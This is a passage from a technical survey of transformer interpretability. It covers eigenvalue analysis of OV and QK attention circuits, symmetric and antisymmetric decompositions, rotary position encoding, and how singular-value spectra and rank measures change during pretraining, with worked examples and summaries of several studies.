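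The eigenvectors explain how this can happen. They are (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1, and (3, −2), with eigenvalue 2, and the angle between them is only about 11 degrees. The second token, (0, 1), is a difference of two much longer vectors:

(0, 1) = (3, −2) − 3 (1, −1)

M doubles the first piece and leaves the other unchanged, which gives (6, −4) − (3, −3) = (3, −1). The difference changes direction because the pieces no longer cancel in the same way, even though each piece keeps its own direction.

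In a symmetric matrix, the eigenvectors are perpendicular and each diagonal entry is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues are positive, every token must raise its own logit. OV circuits are generally not symmetric, so positive eigenvalues don't guarantee this for them. Elhage and colleagues describe positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying on average. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the trace, which is the sum of each token's effect on its own logit. In the example, the diagonal entries are 4 and −1, so tokens raise their own logits by 1.5 on average.

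They therefore suggest looking at the diagonal. This takes little compute because each diagonal entry is the dot product of one row of W_U W_O and one column of W_V W_E. For 50,000 tokens and d_head = 64, the whole diagonal takes about 3.2 million multiplications. They also suggest measuring how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, or how often its own logit is among the k it raises most. The looser, top-k version still counts a head as copying if it attends to a word with a space in front and predicts the same word without one. In their models, all these measures led to the same conclusion as the eigenvalues.

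The measures can still disagree. A matrix whose entries are all 1 has a positivity of 1 and a positive diagonal, so the other measures count it as copying. But attending to any token raises all logits equally, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The ranking test doesn't count this as copying, because no token raises its own logit more than the rest.

### Splitting the QK matrix

An eigenvalue of a QK matrix describes how the head matches positions to each other. If v is a vector of length one and W_QK v = λv, then v^T W_QK v = λ. This means that when the residual streams at two positions both equal v, the attention score between them is λ. A head with mostly positive eigenvalues therefore tends to attend to positions that resemble the current one.

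Previous-token heads need something else, because they should attend from each token to the one before it and not the other way round. To separate matching from direction, write the QK matrix as a sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

W_QK = S + A, with S = (W_QK + W_QK^T)/2 and A = (W_QK − W_QK^T)/2

Swapping query and key leaves x_i^T S x_j unchanged and reverses the sign of x_i^T A x_j. So S measures how well two vectors match regardless of which is the query, while A measures the difference in score between the two directions. Jamil and Kapadia (2026) call S the filtering part and A the routing part in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*. Tokens in a decoder-only model can't attend to later tokens, so the model uses only one direction for each pair of tokens in a text. But the same two tokens can appear in the opposite order in another text, so both directions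 matter.

The simplest antisymmetric example is [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. If one token has the vector (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), a query from the first gives the second a score of 1, a query from the second gives the first a score of −1, and each token gives itself zero. The matrix rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so no real vector keeps its direction, and the eigenvalues are i and −i. No antisymmetric matrix A has a nonzero real eigenvalue, because the score of a real vector with itself, x^T A x, equals its own negative and must be zero.

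The two parts are perpendicular in the sense that their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the whole, which makes it possible to ask how much of the matrix is antisymmetric. The directional fraction is ‖A‖_F / ‖W_QK‖_F. Li uses it alongside a measure based on the eigenvalues, their imaginary share:

imaginary share = Σ |Im λ_i| / Σ |λ_i|

| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Directional fraction | Imaginary share |
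|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| [[0, 4], [1, 0]] | 2, −2 | 0.51 | 0 |
| [[0, 4], [−1, 0]] | 2i, −2i | 0.86 | 1 |
| [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] | i, −i | 1 | 1 |

The middle rows show that the two measures are related but not interchangeable. An identity that O'Desky (2026) states in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* gives the connection:

(directional fraction)² = 1/2 − Σ λ_i² / (2 ‖W_QK‖_F²)

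Real eigenvalues pull the directional fraction below √(1/2) ≈ 0.707 because their squares are positive, while imaginary ones push it above that value because their squares are negative. If the eigenvalues are small compared with the norm, the directional fraction stays near 0.707 whatever their type, but the imaginary share can still take any value.

### The two random baselines

A random QK matrix already looks quite directional, with a directional fraction of about 0.707. The entries in row a, column b and row b, column a are unrelated, so half their sum and half their difference are equally large on average, and S and A each make up about half of the squared norm. O'Desky proves that for normally distributed W_Q and W_K, the expected antisymmetric share of the squared norm is exactly 1/2 − 1/(2 d_model), which is 0.4993 when d_model = 768. This value doesn't depend on d_head, so the same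 baseline works for models with heads of different sizes.

The baseline for the imaginary share is about 0.61 in Li's setting. If a random matrix's eigenvalues were spread evenly over all directions in the complex plane, the average ratio of |Im λ| to |λ| would be 2/π, or about 0.64. But a real random matrix of finite size has some exactly real eigenvalues, about seven on average for a 64 × 64 matrix, and these lower the share. They make up a smaller proportion in larger heads, so the baseline rises slightly with d_head.

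In GPT-2 small, 140 of the 144 heads had a directional fraction more than two standard deviations from Li's baseline, which keeps each head's singular values. Training clearly changes this fraction, mostly by lowering it. O'Desky examined 9,512 heads in 14 decoder-only models and found that 76% to 99% of the heads in each model were more symmetric than random.

Jamil and Kapadia found a similar bias in 1,776 heads from five models, but they measured it by running text. They computed the full matrix of attention scores on six passages, split it in the same way, and divided the norm of the antisymmetric part by that of the symmetric part. The antisymmetric part was larger in only 48 of 720 heads in GPT-2 Large and 17 of 384 in Pythia-410M. The median ratio in Pythia was 0.39, which corresponds to a directional fraction of 0.36. This fraction can't be compared directly with one computed from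 W_QK because it describes the scores on those passages. Still, the results suggest that the symmetric part is also stronger on the inputs a model actually receives.

### A count of signs that shows nothing

The eigenvalues of S are all real, but the number of negative ones does not indicate whether a head is suppressive. In all 9,512 heads that O'Desky examined, S had as many positive as negative nonzero eigenvalues, with 64 of each for a head with d_head = 64. O'Desky discusses an earlier report by Migliarini that 33 of 64 eigenvalues were negative in the symmetric part of one GPT-2 head. Migliarini proposed that these negative eigenvalues caused the head's self-suppressing behaviour, but the figure counted only those among the 64 eigenvalues largest in absolute value.

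The balance follows from how a head builds its scores. The score of a vector with itself is the dot product of its query and key, and any dot product is a difference of two squared lengths:

x^T S x = ¼ ‖W_Q x + W_K x‖² − ¼ ‖W_Q x − W_K x‖²

Each squared length is a sum of d_head squares, so S has d_head positive and d_head negative directions as long as W_Q and W_K together read 2 d_head independent directions. This requires d_model to be at least twice d_head. The condition fails if, for example, W_Q and W_K are identical, because the second term is then always zero. Training doesn't produce such exact coincidences, so trained heads meet the condition, as random heads do.

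Training does affect the sizes of these eigenvalues. O'Desky sorted the positive eigenvalues and the magnitudes of the negative ones and compared the two lists. The positive eigenvalues were stronger in 57.4% of heads and the negative ones in 14.1%, and the two lists nearly matched in the remaining 28.5%. These proportions vary greatly between models. The positive eigenvalues were stronger in 79.2% of heads in OPT-125M and the negative ones in 4.2%, compared with 18.8% and 31.2% in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. S and W_QK have the same trace, and therefore the same eigenvalue sum, so these differences also affect the QK matrix's positivity.

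### Symmetry and the training objective

The symmetry of a QK matrix depends partly on whether the model learns to predict a token from context on both sides or only from the left. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) shows that each training step changes the QK matrix by a weighted sum of terms x_i x_j^T, where token j is the context and token i is being predicted.

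Encoder-only models such as BERT hide some tokens and predict them from the rest of the text. Over the course of training, each of two tokens helps to predict the other, so the pair contributes

β_ij x_i x_j^T + β_ji x_j x_i^T

If the coefficients β_ij and β_ji are similar, this sum is nearly symmetric, and the QK matrix becomes more symmetric as such sums accumulate. Saponati and colleagues assume the coefficients are similar because predicting token i from token j is related to predicting j from i. A decoder-only model predicts each token from earlier ones, so only one of the two terms appears for each pair in a text, and the sum has no tendency towards symmetry.

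To test the prediction, they define a symmetry score,

s = 2 (‖S‖_F² − ‖A‖_F²) / ‖W_QK‖_F²

The symmetry score s is zero at random initialisation, positive when the symmetric part dominates, and negative when the antisymmetric part does. It carries the same information as the directional fraction, since s = 2 − 4 (directional fraction)². Li gives the conversion as 1 − 2 (directional fraction)², which omits the factor of 2 in Saponati and colleagues' printed formula. Both versions rank models the same way, but numbers from the two papers may differ by a factor of two.

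Encoder-only models had clearly higher symmetry scores than decoder-only models across many families of language, vision and audio models. Saponati and colleagues found the same difference when they trained 12-layer models of both kinds themselves. They also initialized some encoder-only models with symmetric QK matrices. This reduced the training time needed to reach the usual final loss by 26% to 73% in four-layer models and by 0% to 35% in 12-layer models, depending on the dataset.

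These results are consistent with O'Desky's finding that most heads in decoder-only models are more symmetric than random, because decoders can be less symmetric than encoders and still more symmetric than random. Saponati and colleagues also analyzed one matrix per layer, which combines all its heads, so their measurement could miss a few strongly directional heads. Their argument explains why encoders are symmetric, but O'Desky notes that the milder bias in decoders remains unexplained.

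Saponati and colleagues also define a directionality score, which despite its name is unrelated to the directional fraction. It compares the norms of unusually large rows with those of unusually large columns in the QK matrix. They find that decoders tend to have more of the large columns. Rotating the residual stream, and all the matrices that read from it or write to it, would change the rows and columns without changing what the model does, which is one reason to be cautious about this score. The directional fraction and the eigenvalues would stay the same.

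### Do different kinds of heads have different eigenvalues?

Li tested whether these measures are related to what individual heads do by comparing them with behavioural scores from running the model, for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The table gives the rank correlations. The positive share is the fraction of total eigenvalue magnitude that comes from positive eigenvalues.

| Behaviour | Directional fraction | Positive share |
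|---|---|---|
| attends to the previous token | +0.47 | −0.63 |
| attends to duplicates of the current token | −0.59 | +0.59 |
| induction | −0.50 | +0.57 |
| copying by the OV matrix | not significant | not significant |

Previous-token heads need a direction and duplicate-token heads need a match, so their results are as expected. Li had predicted that induction heads would be directional, but the opposite was true. His explanation is that the previous-token head supplies the shift by one position, so the induction head only has to match the current token with a copy. The positive share also correlates strongly (r = 0.96) with a measure of how strongly the head matches each token's embedding with itself. The pattern is weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the correlation between the positive share and attention to the previous token is −0.30.

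An induction head's own QK matrix doesn't need positive eigenvalues, however. Suppose it is [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], which is purely antisymmetric, and the previous-token head's OV matrix is [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. The earlier head rotates the vector it copies by 90 degrees and the induction head rotates it back, so the product of the two matrices is the identity, which matches every token with itself. This matching is visible only in the product, which is what Elhage and colleagues tested. Positive eigenvalues in the induction head's own QK matrix suggest that the earlier head's copy stays close to its original direction, which seems to be true in GPT-2 but might not be in other models.

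### Previous-token heads under different position encodings

How a head's eigenvalues relate to its attention to the previous token depends on how the model encodes position. Li compared seven models that, between them, use three methods of encoding position.

- GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B learn a vector for each absolute position and add it to the residual stream.
- BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from the attention score in proportion to distance.
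- Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B use rotary encoding, on a quarter of each head's dimensions in the Pythia models and on all of them in Llama.

For each model, he ranked all the heads by imaginary share and noted where the five that attended most strongly to the previous token fell.

| Model | Position encoding | d_head | Median percentile of the five heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned absolute | 64 | 21 |
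| OPT-1.3B | learned absolute | 64 | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned absolute | 128 | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 96 | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | rotary, 25% | 64 | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, 25% | 128 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | rotary, 100% | 128 | 79 |

The groups don't overlap, and this holds when Li uses the top one, three or ten heads, or leaves out any single model. Head size doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410m all have d_head = 64.

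Li's explanation is that with learned positions, a head can find the previous token by comparing position vectors. Neighbouring positions have similar vectors, so a nearly symmetric QK matrix can match them. ALiBi adds position to the attention score separately, so the QK matrix doesn't have to represent it. Rotary encoding expresses position through rotations, so a head that depends on position has rotational structure in its weights.

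The word "rotational" can mislead here, because the imaginary share of previous-token heads in the rotary models is close to the random value of 0.61. They stand out because the other heads have moved further from that value, to medians of 0.40 to 0.45. Previous-token heads appear to keep a rotational structure that is there from the start and that most heads lose. Li also follows this process through Pythia's checkpoints.

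Only one of the 35 ways to choose three models out of seven puts the three rotary models on top, so the permutation test gives p = 1/35 ≈ 0.029, the lowest value possible with seven models. This probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats the two Pythia models as independent although they come from the same family. Counting them as one model would raise the lowest possible value to 1/15, or about 0.067. Li also seems to have chosen the statistic after looking at the data. Li first tested whether, across all heads of a model, the imaginary share adds information about previous-token behaviour beyond the directional fraction. That correlation was positive in every rotary model, but also in OPT-1.3B, GPT-Neo-1.3B and BLOOM-1b1, so it didn't separate the rotary models from the others.

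The correlation over all heads can be misleading. In GPT-2 small, the imaginary share correlates positively with the previous-token score (0.29), yet the five strongest previous-token heads are at the 21st percentile for imaginary share. Most heads barely attend to the previous token, and small differences among them dominate the correlation.

A replication would also have to settle how Li's main measure, D_head, is defined. His formula is the imaginary share given above, but he describes D_head as a combination of a separate "imaginary mass" and another property. In GPT-2, imaginary mass correlates with the previous-token score at 0.56, compared with 0.29 for D_head. Anyone repeating the comparison should take the definition from his released code. The study is a single-author preprint and covers only one ALiBi model, so its support is weakest for general claims about ALiBi.

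### What the static QK matrix leaves out under rotary encoding

In a rotary model, W_QK gives the true attention score only when a position attends to itself, so its eigenvalues can miss part of what a head does, though the missing part has an exact formula.

Rotary encoding divides the dimensions of queries and keys into pairs and turns pair t by an angle θ_t for every position in the text. If one treats each pair as a complex number, turning it means multiplying it by a number of length one. Write a_t for the query's number at position i and b_t for the key's number at position j, both before turning. Their contribution to the unrotated score is the real part of a_t times the complex conjugate of b_t. This product depends on x_i and x_j through a complex matrix M_t, built from the rows of W_Q and W_K that belong to the pair. With rotation included, the score is

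score(i, j) = Σ_t [ cos(δθ_t) x_i^T Re(M_t) x_j + sin(δθ_t) x_i^T Im(M_t) x_j ], with δ = j − i

For the previous token, δ = −1. The cosine is the same at δ = −1 as at δ = 1, but the sine changes sign. So, for fixed vectors x_i and x_j, only the imaginary parts Im(M_t) can make the score depend on which comes first.

Setting δ = 0 turns every cosine into 1 and every sine into 0, which leaves the sum of the real parts Re(M_t). If all dimensions are rotary, that sum is W_QK. In a partly rotary model such as Pythia, W_QK also includes the unrotated dimensions. In both cases, W_QK doesn't include the imaginary parts.

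For example, suppose the residual stream has a component that equals 1 at every position, and a head uses only this component and one rotary pair, which turns by 60 degrees per position. (The fastest pair in the original rotary design turns by about 57 degrees.) Let the key's number be 1, and let the query's number have length 1 and an angle of −60 degrees. The score is then cos(60° × δ + 60°).

| Position attended to | δ | Score |
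|---|---|---|
| next (if the model could look ahead) | 1 | −0.5 |
| current | 0 | 0.5 |
| one back | −1 | 1 |
| two back | −2 | 0.5 |
| three back | −3 | −0.5 |

This head prefers the previous token regardless of the text. Yet its static QK matrix on that component is the single number 0.5, which is symmetric and has a directional fraction of zero. With one pair, the score would return to 1 seven positions back, so a real head needs several pairs with different angles to avoid repeats. In small rotary models that Li trained with a penalty on the antisymmetric part, the previous-token head also had a directional fraction of 0.005 or less and still attended to the previous token.

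The checkpoint still contains the missing part, but recovering it requires having W_Q and W_K separately and knowing which dimensions form a pair. Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix G and W_K by its inverse transpose still preserves W_QK, but in these models it changes the scores between different positions unless G commutes with the rotations.

Li measured the share of each head's rotary weights, by squared norm, that lies in the imaginary parts. This share correlated with attention to the previous token at 0.53 in Pythia-410m, 0.42 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.50 in Llama-3-8B. As a control, Li repeated the calculation on the three models that use learned positions instead of rotary encoding, pairing their dimensions as if they were rotary, and found no significant correlation.

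He then tested whether this rotary structure accounts for the link between the imaginary share of the eigenvalues and previous-token behaviour. After he controlled for the size of the imaginary parts and the frequencies at which they occur, the extra information in the eigenvalues shrank by 47% or 61% in Pythia-410m, 10% or 38% in Pythia-1.4B, and 70% or about 98% in Llama-3-8B, depending on the statistical method. All these quantities come from the same weights, so the overlap doesn't establish that one causes another.

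Li also tested how much of the effect depends on the exact rotations by shuffling the pairing of the rotary dimensions in the two Pythia models. These shuffled controls still removed 31% to 38% of the extra information on average. The true pairing did better than the shuffled ones in Pythia-410m (p = 0.039), but not clearly so in Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.12). Much of the overlap may therefore come from how strongly a head uses its rotary dimensions, regardless of how they are paired.

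## What do singular-value spectra and effective rank show during pretraining?

A singular-value spectrum lists a matrix's singular values from largest to smallest. Researchers can compute one for every matrix in every checkpoint and plot how it changes. They don't have to choose two heads, as they would for a composition score, or start with a hypothesis about what a head copies or matches, as they would for an eigenvalue test. The plots show when the weights changed, but whether they also show a particular circuit forming depends on which matrices the researchers use and how they summarise the spectrum.

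### Three ways to count directions

The singular values of a trained weight matrix, s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ s_r, are nearly all above zero, so its plain rank hardly changes. Three other measures give less weight to small singular values.

The effective rank turns them into shares of their total and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

p_i = s_i / Σ_k s_k, effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

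The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value:

stable rank = Σ_i s_i² / s_1²

The energy rank is the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to a chosen share of Σ_i s_i², often 99%.

For the spectrum (3, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the entropy is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 6 ≈ 1.24 and the effective rank is √12 ≈ 3.46. The squares sum to 12 and the largest is 9, so the stable rank is 12/9 ≈ 1.33. The three largest values account for 11/12 of the energy, or about 92%, so reaching 99% requires all four.

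| Spectrum | Effective rank | Stable rank | 99% energy rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 3.46 | 1.33 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The stable rank depends heavily on the largest singular value, while the effective rank responds more to the many small ones, so the two can move in opposite directions. If training changed the spectrum from (3, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 0, 0), the effective rank would fall from 3.46 to 2 and the stable rank would rise from 1.33 to 2. Papers using different measures could therefore disagree about whether rank fell or rose. The energy rank depends on the threshold. For (3, 1, 1, 1) it is 4 at 99%, 3 at 90% and 1 at 75%.

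### The spectrum of a random matrix

At the start of training, the entries of a weight matrix are usually independent random numbers. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of such a matrix when it is large. If the matrix is m × n with m ≥ n, and its entries have mean zero and variance σ², nearly all the singular values lie between

σ(√m − √n) and σ(√m + √n)

For one head's W_Q in GPT-2 small, which is 64 × 768, the range is 19.7σ to 35.7σ. The whole query projection, which stacks the W_Q of all 12 heads in a layer, is 768 × 768, and its range is 0 to 55.4σ. A square random matrix thus has some very strong and some very weak directions before it has learned anything. The law gives these approximate baselines:

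| Measure | One head (64 × 768) | Whole projection (768 × 768) |
|---|---|---|
| rank | 64 | 768 |
| effective rank | 63 | 618 |
| 99% energy rank | 63 | 592 |
| stable rank | 39 | 192 |

A stable rank of 192 out of 768 might look like strong compression, but it is the value for pure noise.

Singular values well above the upper edge mean that the matrix entries are no longer independent, so these outliers are a sign of learned structure. To find them, *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) first shuffles the entries, which destroys any structure but keeps the same numbers. It uses the shuffled matrix to estimate the upper edge, subtracts the contribution of the values above that edge from the estimated variance, and recalculates the edge. Without this correction, strong outliers would inflate the variance and push the edge too high.

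A weight matrix can contain learned structure even if its spectrum has no outliers. Suppose training adds a single direction of strength θ to an m × n random matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ. By a standard result in random matrix theory, this produces an outlier only if θ is greater than σ(mn)^(1/4), which for a square matrix is half the upper edge of the random singular values.

Training can also change the shape of the whole upper end of the spectrum. The Marchenko–Pastur distribution stops sharply at its edge, but many trained matrices have a heavy tail, where large values become gradually rarer. Researchers often fit a power law to this tail, with the density of λ = s²/m proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. They check the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. Martin and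 Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization links heavier tails to better models. The fit has little data for a single head, because a head with d_head = 128 has only 128 singular values, and only the largest belong to the tail.

### Early settling of queries and keys

In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) tracked the stable rank of every weight matrix in models with 6 to 87 million parameters. For each type of matrix, they averaged the stable rank over all layers. Their main attention-only model has 20 layers and 24 million parameters, and they trained it on 105 billion tokens. They compared it with standard transformers, which also have MLP layers.

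In every model, the stable rank of the query and key matrices levelled off within the first quarter of training. In the attention-only models, the output projection W_O, which writes into the residual stream, kept gaining stable rank while the learning rate was constant and lost some only when the learning rate fell at the end. In the standard models, the second MLP matrix, which also writes into the residual stream, followed this pattern instead. Ndubuaku and colleagues conclude that a model learns early where to attend and keeps adding to what it writes into the residual stream. They also suggest that W_O takes over some of the storage that MLP layers normally provide.

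The timing is coarse because the checkpoints are a quarter of a training run apart. At 1.05 million tokens per step, a quarter of the longest run is about 25,000 steps, and the queries and keys could have settled at any point in that interval. A matrix can also keep changing while its stable rank stays constant. The heads could rotate the directions they read from, and so attend to different tokens, without any change in the singular values.

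The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, strongly affected the level at which the queries and keys settled. Ndubuaku and colleagues compared AdamW, which scales each weight's update separately, with Muon, which adjusts each matrix's update so that the update's singular values are about equal. Muon kept the query and key spectra two to three times flatter than AdamW did, in models with and without MLP layers, but the optimiser made no difference to the value matrices.

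The design of Muon partly explains the flatter spectra. Weyl's inequality implies that adding an update to a matrix changes each singular value by at most the update's largest singular value. For Muon that is roughly the learning rate, so no singular value can grow by much more than that in one step. But Ndubuaku and colleagues note that this limits only how fast the spectrum changes and doesn't predict where it ends up.

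The flatter spectra barely improved performance. After 30 billion tokens, with the learning rate tuned for each combination of optimiser and architecture, the choice of optimiser changed the loss by only about 0.002 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) in either architecture. A difference in stable rank between two models may therefore reflect their optimisers rather than their circuits. Even within one of these models, the stable ranks of the query and key matrices aren't directly comparable, because the matrices have different shapes. Pairs of query heads share a key head, so in the main model W_Q is 512 × 512 and W_K is 256 × 512, with random baselines of about 128 and 88 respectively.

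### The shape of the spectrum and the weights themselves

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, tracked the whole spectrum instead of a single rank. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion. At each point in training, they divided the singular values of a projection by their sum, which removes the overall scale and leaves the shape. They also measured the cosine similarity between the current and final spectra, and between the current and final weights.

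In all four models, the spectrum neared its final shape long before the weights neared their final values. In the smaller GPT-2 model, the spectrum reached this point at about step 1,000. Until then, the normalised spectrum changed by up to about 0.01 between consecutive measurements, and the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4. Afterwards, the changes shrank to about 0.0001 and the loss fell much more slowly. The spectra of MLP matrices changed less than those of attention matrices, but both settled at about the same time.

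Cosine similarity between spectra tends to be high, because all singular values are positive and both lists run from largest to smallest. For example, if a matrix has 768 singular values equal to 1 and only the first rises to 5, the cosine similarity between the old and new spectra is 0.99, but the stable rank falls from 768 to 32. An outlier can therefore appear or disappear late in training while the similarity stays close to 1.

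Part of the settling also follows from the growth of the weights. If an update can change each singular value by only a limited amount, it makes less difference to the normalised spectrum as the weights get larger. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a model with one attention head, where the change per step eventually falls below a bound proportional to

learning rate / ‖W‖

So the shape can settle even if the updates stay as large. The proof assumes that the weight norms keep growing, but weight decay can prevent this by shrinking the weights slightly at every step. In the models that Borodin and colleagues trained with weight decay, the norms were highest at around 100 billion tokens and lower in models trained for longer.

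Zhang and colleagues also prove, under further assumptions, that the change in the spectrum limits how quickly the loss can fall once the spectrum has settled. In the full-sized models, the main evidence for such a link is timing, but many quantities change quickly at the start of training and slowly afterwards. The end of this first phase doesn't show when any particular circuit formed, because all the projections reach it together and a circuit could still form later through changes in the singular vectors (the directions associated with the singular values).

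### Outliers and peaks at larger token budgets

Borodin and colleagues studied individual attention heads in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with 16 layers of 16 heads, which they trained on budgets from 20 to 400 billion tokens. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra of the heads' query matrices had begun to form a power-law tail. From 100 billion tokens on, the spectra had outliers and several narrow peaks, which fit neither a power law nor the Marchenko–Pastur law. Around the same budget, some attention matrices developed a much lower effective rank than the rest.

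The complicated spectra also appeared in 1B and 7B models trained on 4 trillion tokens and in a 13B model trained on 5 trillion. MLP spectra stayed close to a power law at every training budget, but the fit worsened with more tokens even as the models improved. Borodin and colleagues therefore consider a power-law tail necessary but not sufficient for a good model.

The apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found that the spectrum settles early, may come from differences in measurement and training length. A spectrum's shape can settle early by the cosine measure and still have a few outliers, and a whole projection can look smooth even if the spectra of its separate heads have peaks. The training runs behind these results were also much longer. Even the smallest OLMo budget, 20 billion tokens, takes about 9,500 steps at the batch size Borodin and colleagues list for the 1B model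 (512 sequences of 4,096 tokens), far beyond step 1,000 in the smaller GPT-2.

Borodin and colleagues trained a separate model for each budget from 20 to 400 billion tokens, with a full learning-rate cycle each time, rather than saving checkpoints from one run. Heads with the same number in different models needn't correspond, so comparing the models can't show how a particular head developed. It also can't separate the effect of more data from that of a longer learning-rate schedule.

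Borodin and colleagues then continued training on specialised data, such as mathematics, and found that the singular vectors near the peaks changed the most. This may not mean that the peaks hold what the model adapts, because singular vectors are poorly determined when their singular values are nearly equal. If the values are exactly equal, any rotation of the vectors within the space they span gives an equally valid decomposition. A tiny change to the matrix can therefore turn the vectors at a narrow peak by a large angle, even if the space they span hardly moves. Comparing whole subspaces, as the projection kernel does, would avoid this problem.

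### Falling rank in whole matrices

Other studies report that rank falls during most of training. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked the singular values of networks for images, speech and text, including a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. The largest singular values grew disproportionately fast, and the effective rank fell in nearly all the matrices. He also offers evidence from Pythia models with up to 3 billion parameters. Stronger weight decay made the rank fall further.

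Yunis uses the name "effective rank" for the entropy itself, without the exponential, divided by the plain rank. For (3, 1, 1, 1), this gives 1.24/4 = 0.31, whereas the exponential of the entropy is 3.46. A flat spectrum of rank r gives (ln r)/r rather than 1. That is 0.065 for 64 singular values and 0.009 for 768, so a large matrix scores lower than a small one even if both have flat spectra. The measure is therefore suitable for following one matrix through training but not for comparing matrices of different sizes.

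The definition may also explain an apparent conflict over the second MLP matrix, whose stable rank rose in the standard models of Ndubuaku and colleagues. The entropy of a spectrum can fall while its stable rank rises, as when the singular values change from (3, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 0, 0). The two studies also used different data and training settings, so settling the question would require computing both measures on the same checkpoints.

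To test whether the large singular values matter more, Yunis removed half of the singular values from every matrix except the last layer and measured the loss without further training. The networks performed nearly as well as before when they kept the larger half, but much worse when they kept the smaller half. So the directions with larger singular values carry most of what the network has learned, though the test changes all these matrices at once and doesn't separate one function from another.

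In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) combined a spectral analysis with a detailed test of behaviour. They trained a model with the OPT-125M architecture on 100 million words and saved checkpoints over about 30,000 steps. For each of the model's 12 layers, they calculated the 99% energy rank of the whole query, key, value and output projections.

The energy rank started at 590 to 592, about the same as the random baseline of 592, and fell by roughly 3% to 7%, to between 550 and 575. The decrease was similar in all layers and all four projections. The model was also tested on 67 types of grammatical contrast, using pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. In 24 types, the model came to prefer the ungrammatical sentences early in training and still did so at the end. In 34 types, it preferred the grammatical ones throughout. The energy rank fell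 smoothly while the model learned some rules correctly and others wrongly, so it couldn't have served as a warning of the errors.

Manna and colleagues used it instead to check whether any layer had stopped working, which would have shown up as a collapse in rank. They found none. They also saw the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value jump to between 100,000 and a million in some layers early in training, which they attribute to the optimiser. Chance alone could explain an occasional jump of this size while the weights are still nearly random. The smallest singular value of a square random matrix is close to zero, and for normally distributed entries the ratio exceeds 100,000 in about 1.5% of 768 × 768 matrices. The model has 48 projections of that size.

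The norms of the matrices were more informative about timing. They were almost the same in all layers until about step 4,000, then moved apart between steps 4,000 and 6,000. This is close to when Manna and colleagues think the model's grammatical preferences took shape, between steps 5,000 and 7,000. But the norms, too, changed over whole layers, and they don't connect a layer to any one contrast. According to the paper's settings, the learning rate was due to rise for 32,000 steps, so the run ended before the rate peaked, and the results don't cover the later phase in which most training runs lower it.

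### Does a change in the spectrum identify a circuit?

None of these five studies connects a change in one head's spectrum to a named circuit, such as a previous-token head feeding an induction head. Four of them analyse whole projections, where a change in a single head is hard to recognise.

Suppose the 12 heads in a layer each have 64 singular values of 1 and read from separate directions, so the whole query projection has 768 singular values of 1. One head then specialises completely, reading from a single direction with a singular value of 8, which keeps its Frobenius norm the same. The other heads don't change.

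| Measure of the whole projection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| effective rank | 768 | 696 |
| 99% energy rank | 761 | 698 |
| stable rank | 768 | 12 |

One head has lost 63 of its 64 directions, but the effective rank and the energy rank fall by only 8% to 9%. The same decrease could come from all 12 heads losing a few directions each. The stable rank falls much more, but it doesn't identify the head responsible, and averaging over 20 layers would reduce its drop to about 5%.

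Calculating a separate spectrum for each head solves this problem, but the spectra still cannot show whether a later head reads what an earlier one writes. That depends on the squared cosines between the two heads' singular vectors, whereas the singular values determine only the weights a_i and b_j in the expansion of the squared composition score. Rotating everything the earlier head writes into directions that the later head does not read would break the connection but leave both spectra unchanged, so no rank measure can detect the difference. Using W_Q and W_K separately, as these studies do, is also a problem because their spectra can change while W_QK and the head's behaviour stay the same.

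Experiments by Borodin and colleagues show how much the directions matter in a real model. They kept a checkpoint's singular vectors but shuffled the singular values among them. This left every rank measure unchanged, because the set of singular values was the same, but the model's quality fell almost to zero. Shuffling only the values in the bulk of the spectrum did little damage.

In the other experiment, the researchers continued training a model on mathematics, which improved its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They then replaced the singular values of the attention and MLP matrices with those from before the additional training, keeping the new singular vectors. The accuracy stayed the same. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from changes in the singular vectors, which a plot of the model's effective rank over time would not have shown.

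Borodin and colleagues also tested whether a single head's spectrum indicates the head's importance for the new ability. They ranked the heads by various criteria. For each ranking, they returned the heads to their earlier weights in that order, and then in the reverse order, while measuring accuracy on GSM8K. A criterion that separates important heads from unimportant ones produces a large area between the two accuracy curves.

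| Criterion for ranking the heads | Area, 1B model | Area, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| change in accuracy when only that head goes back | 19.1 | 5.0 |
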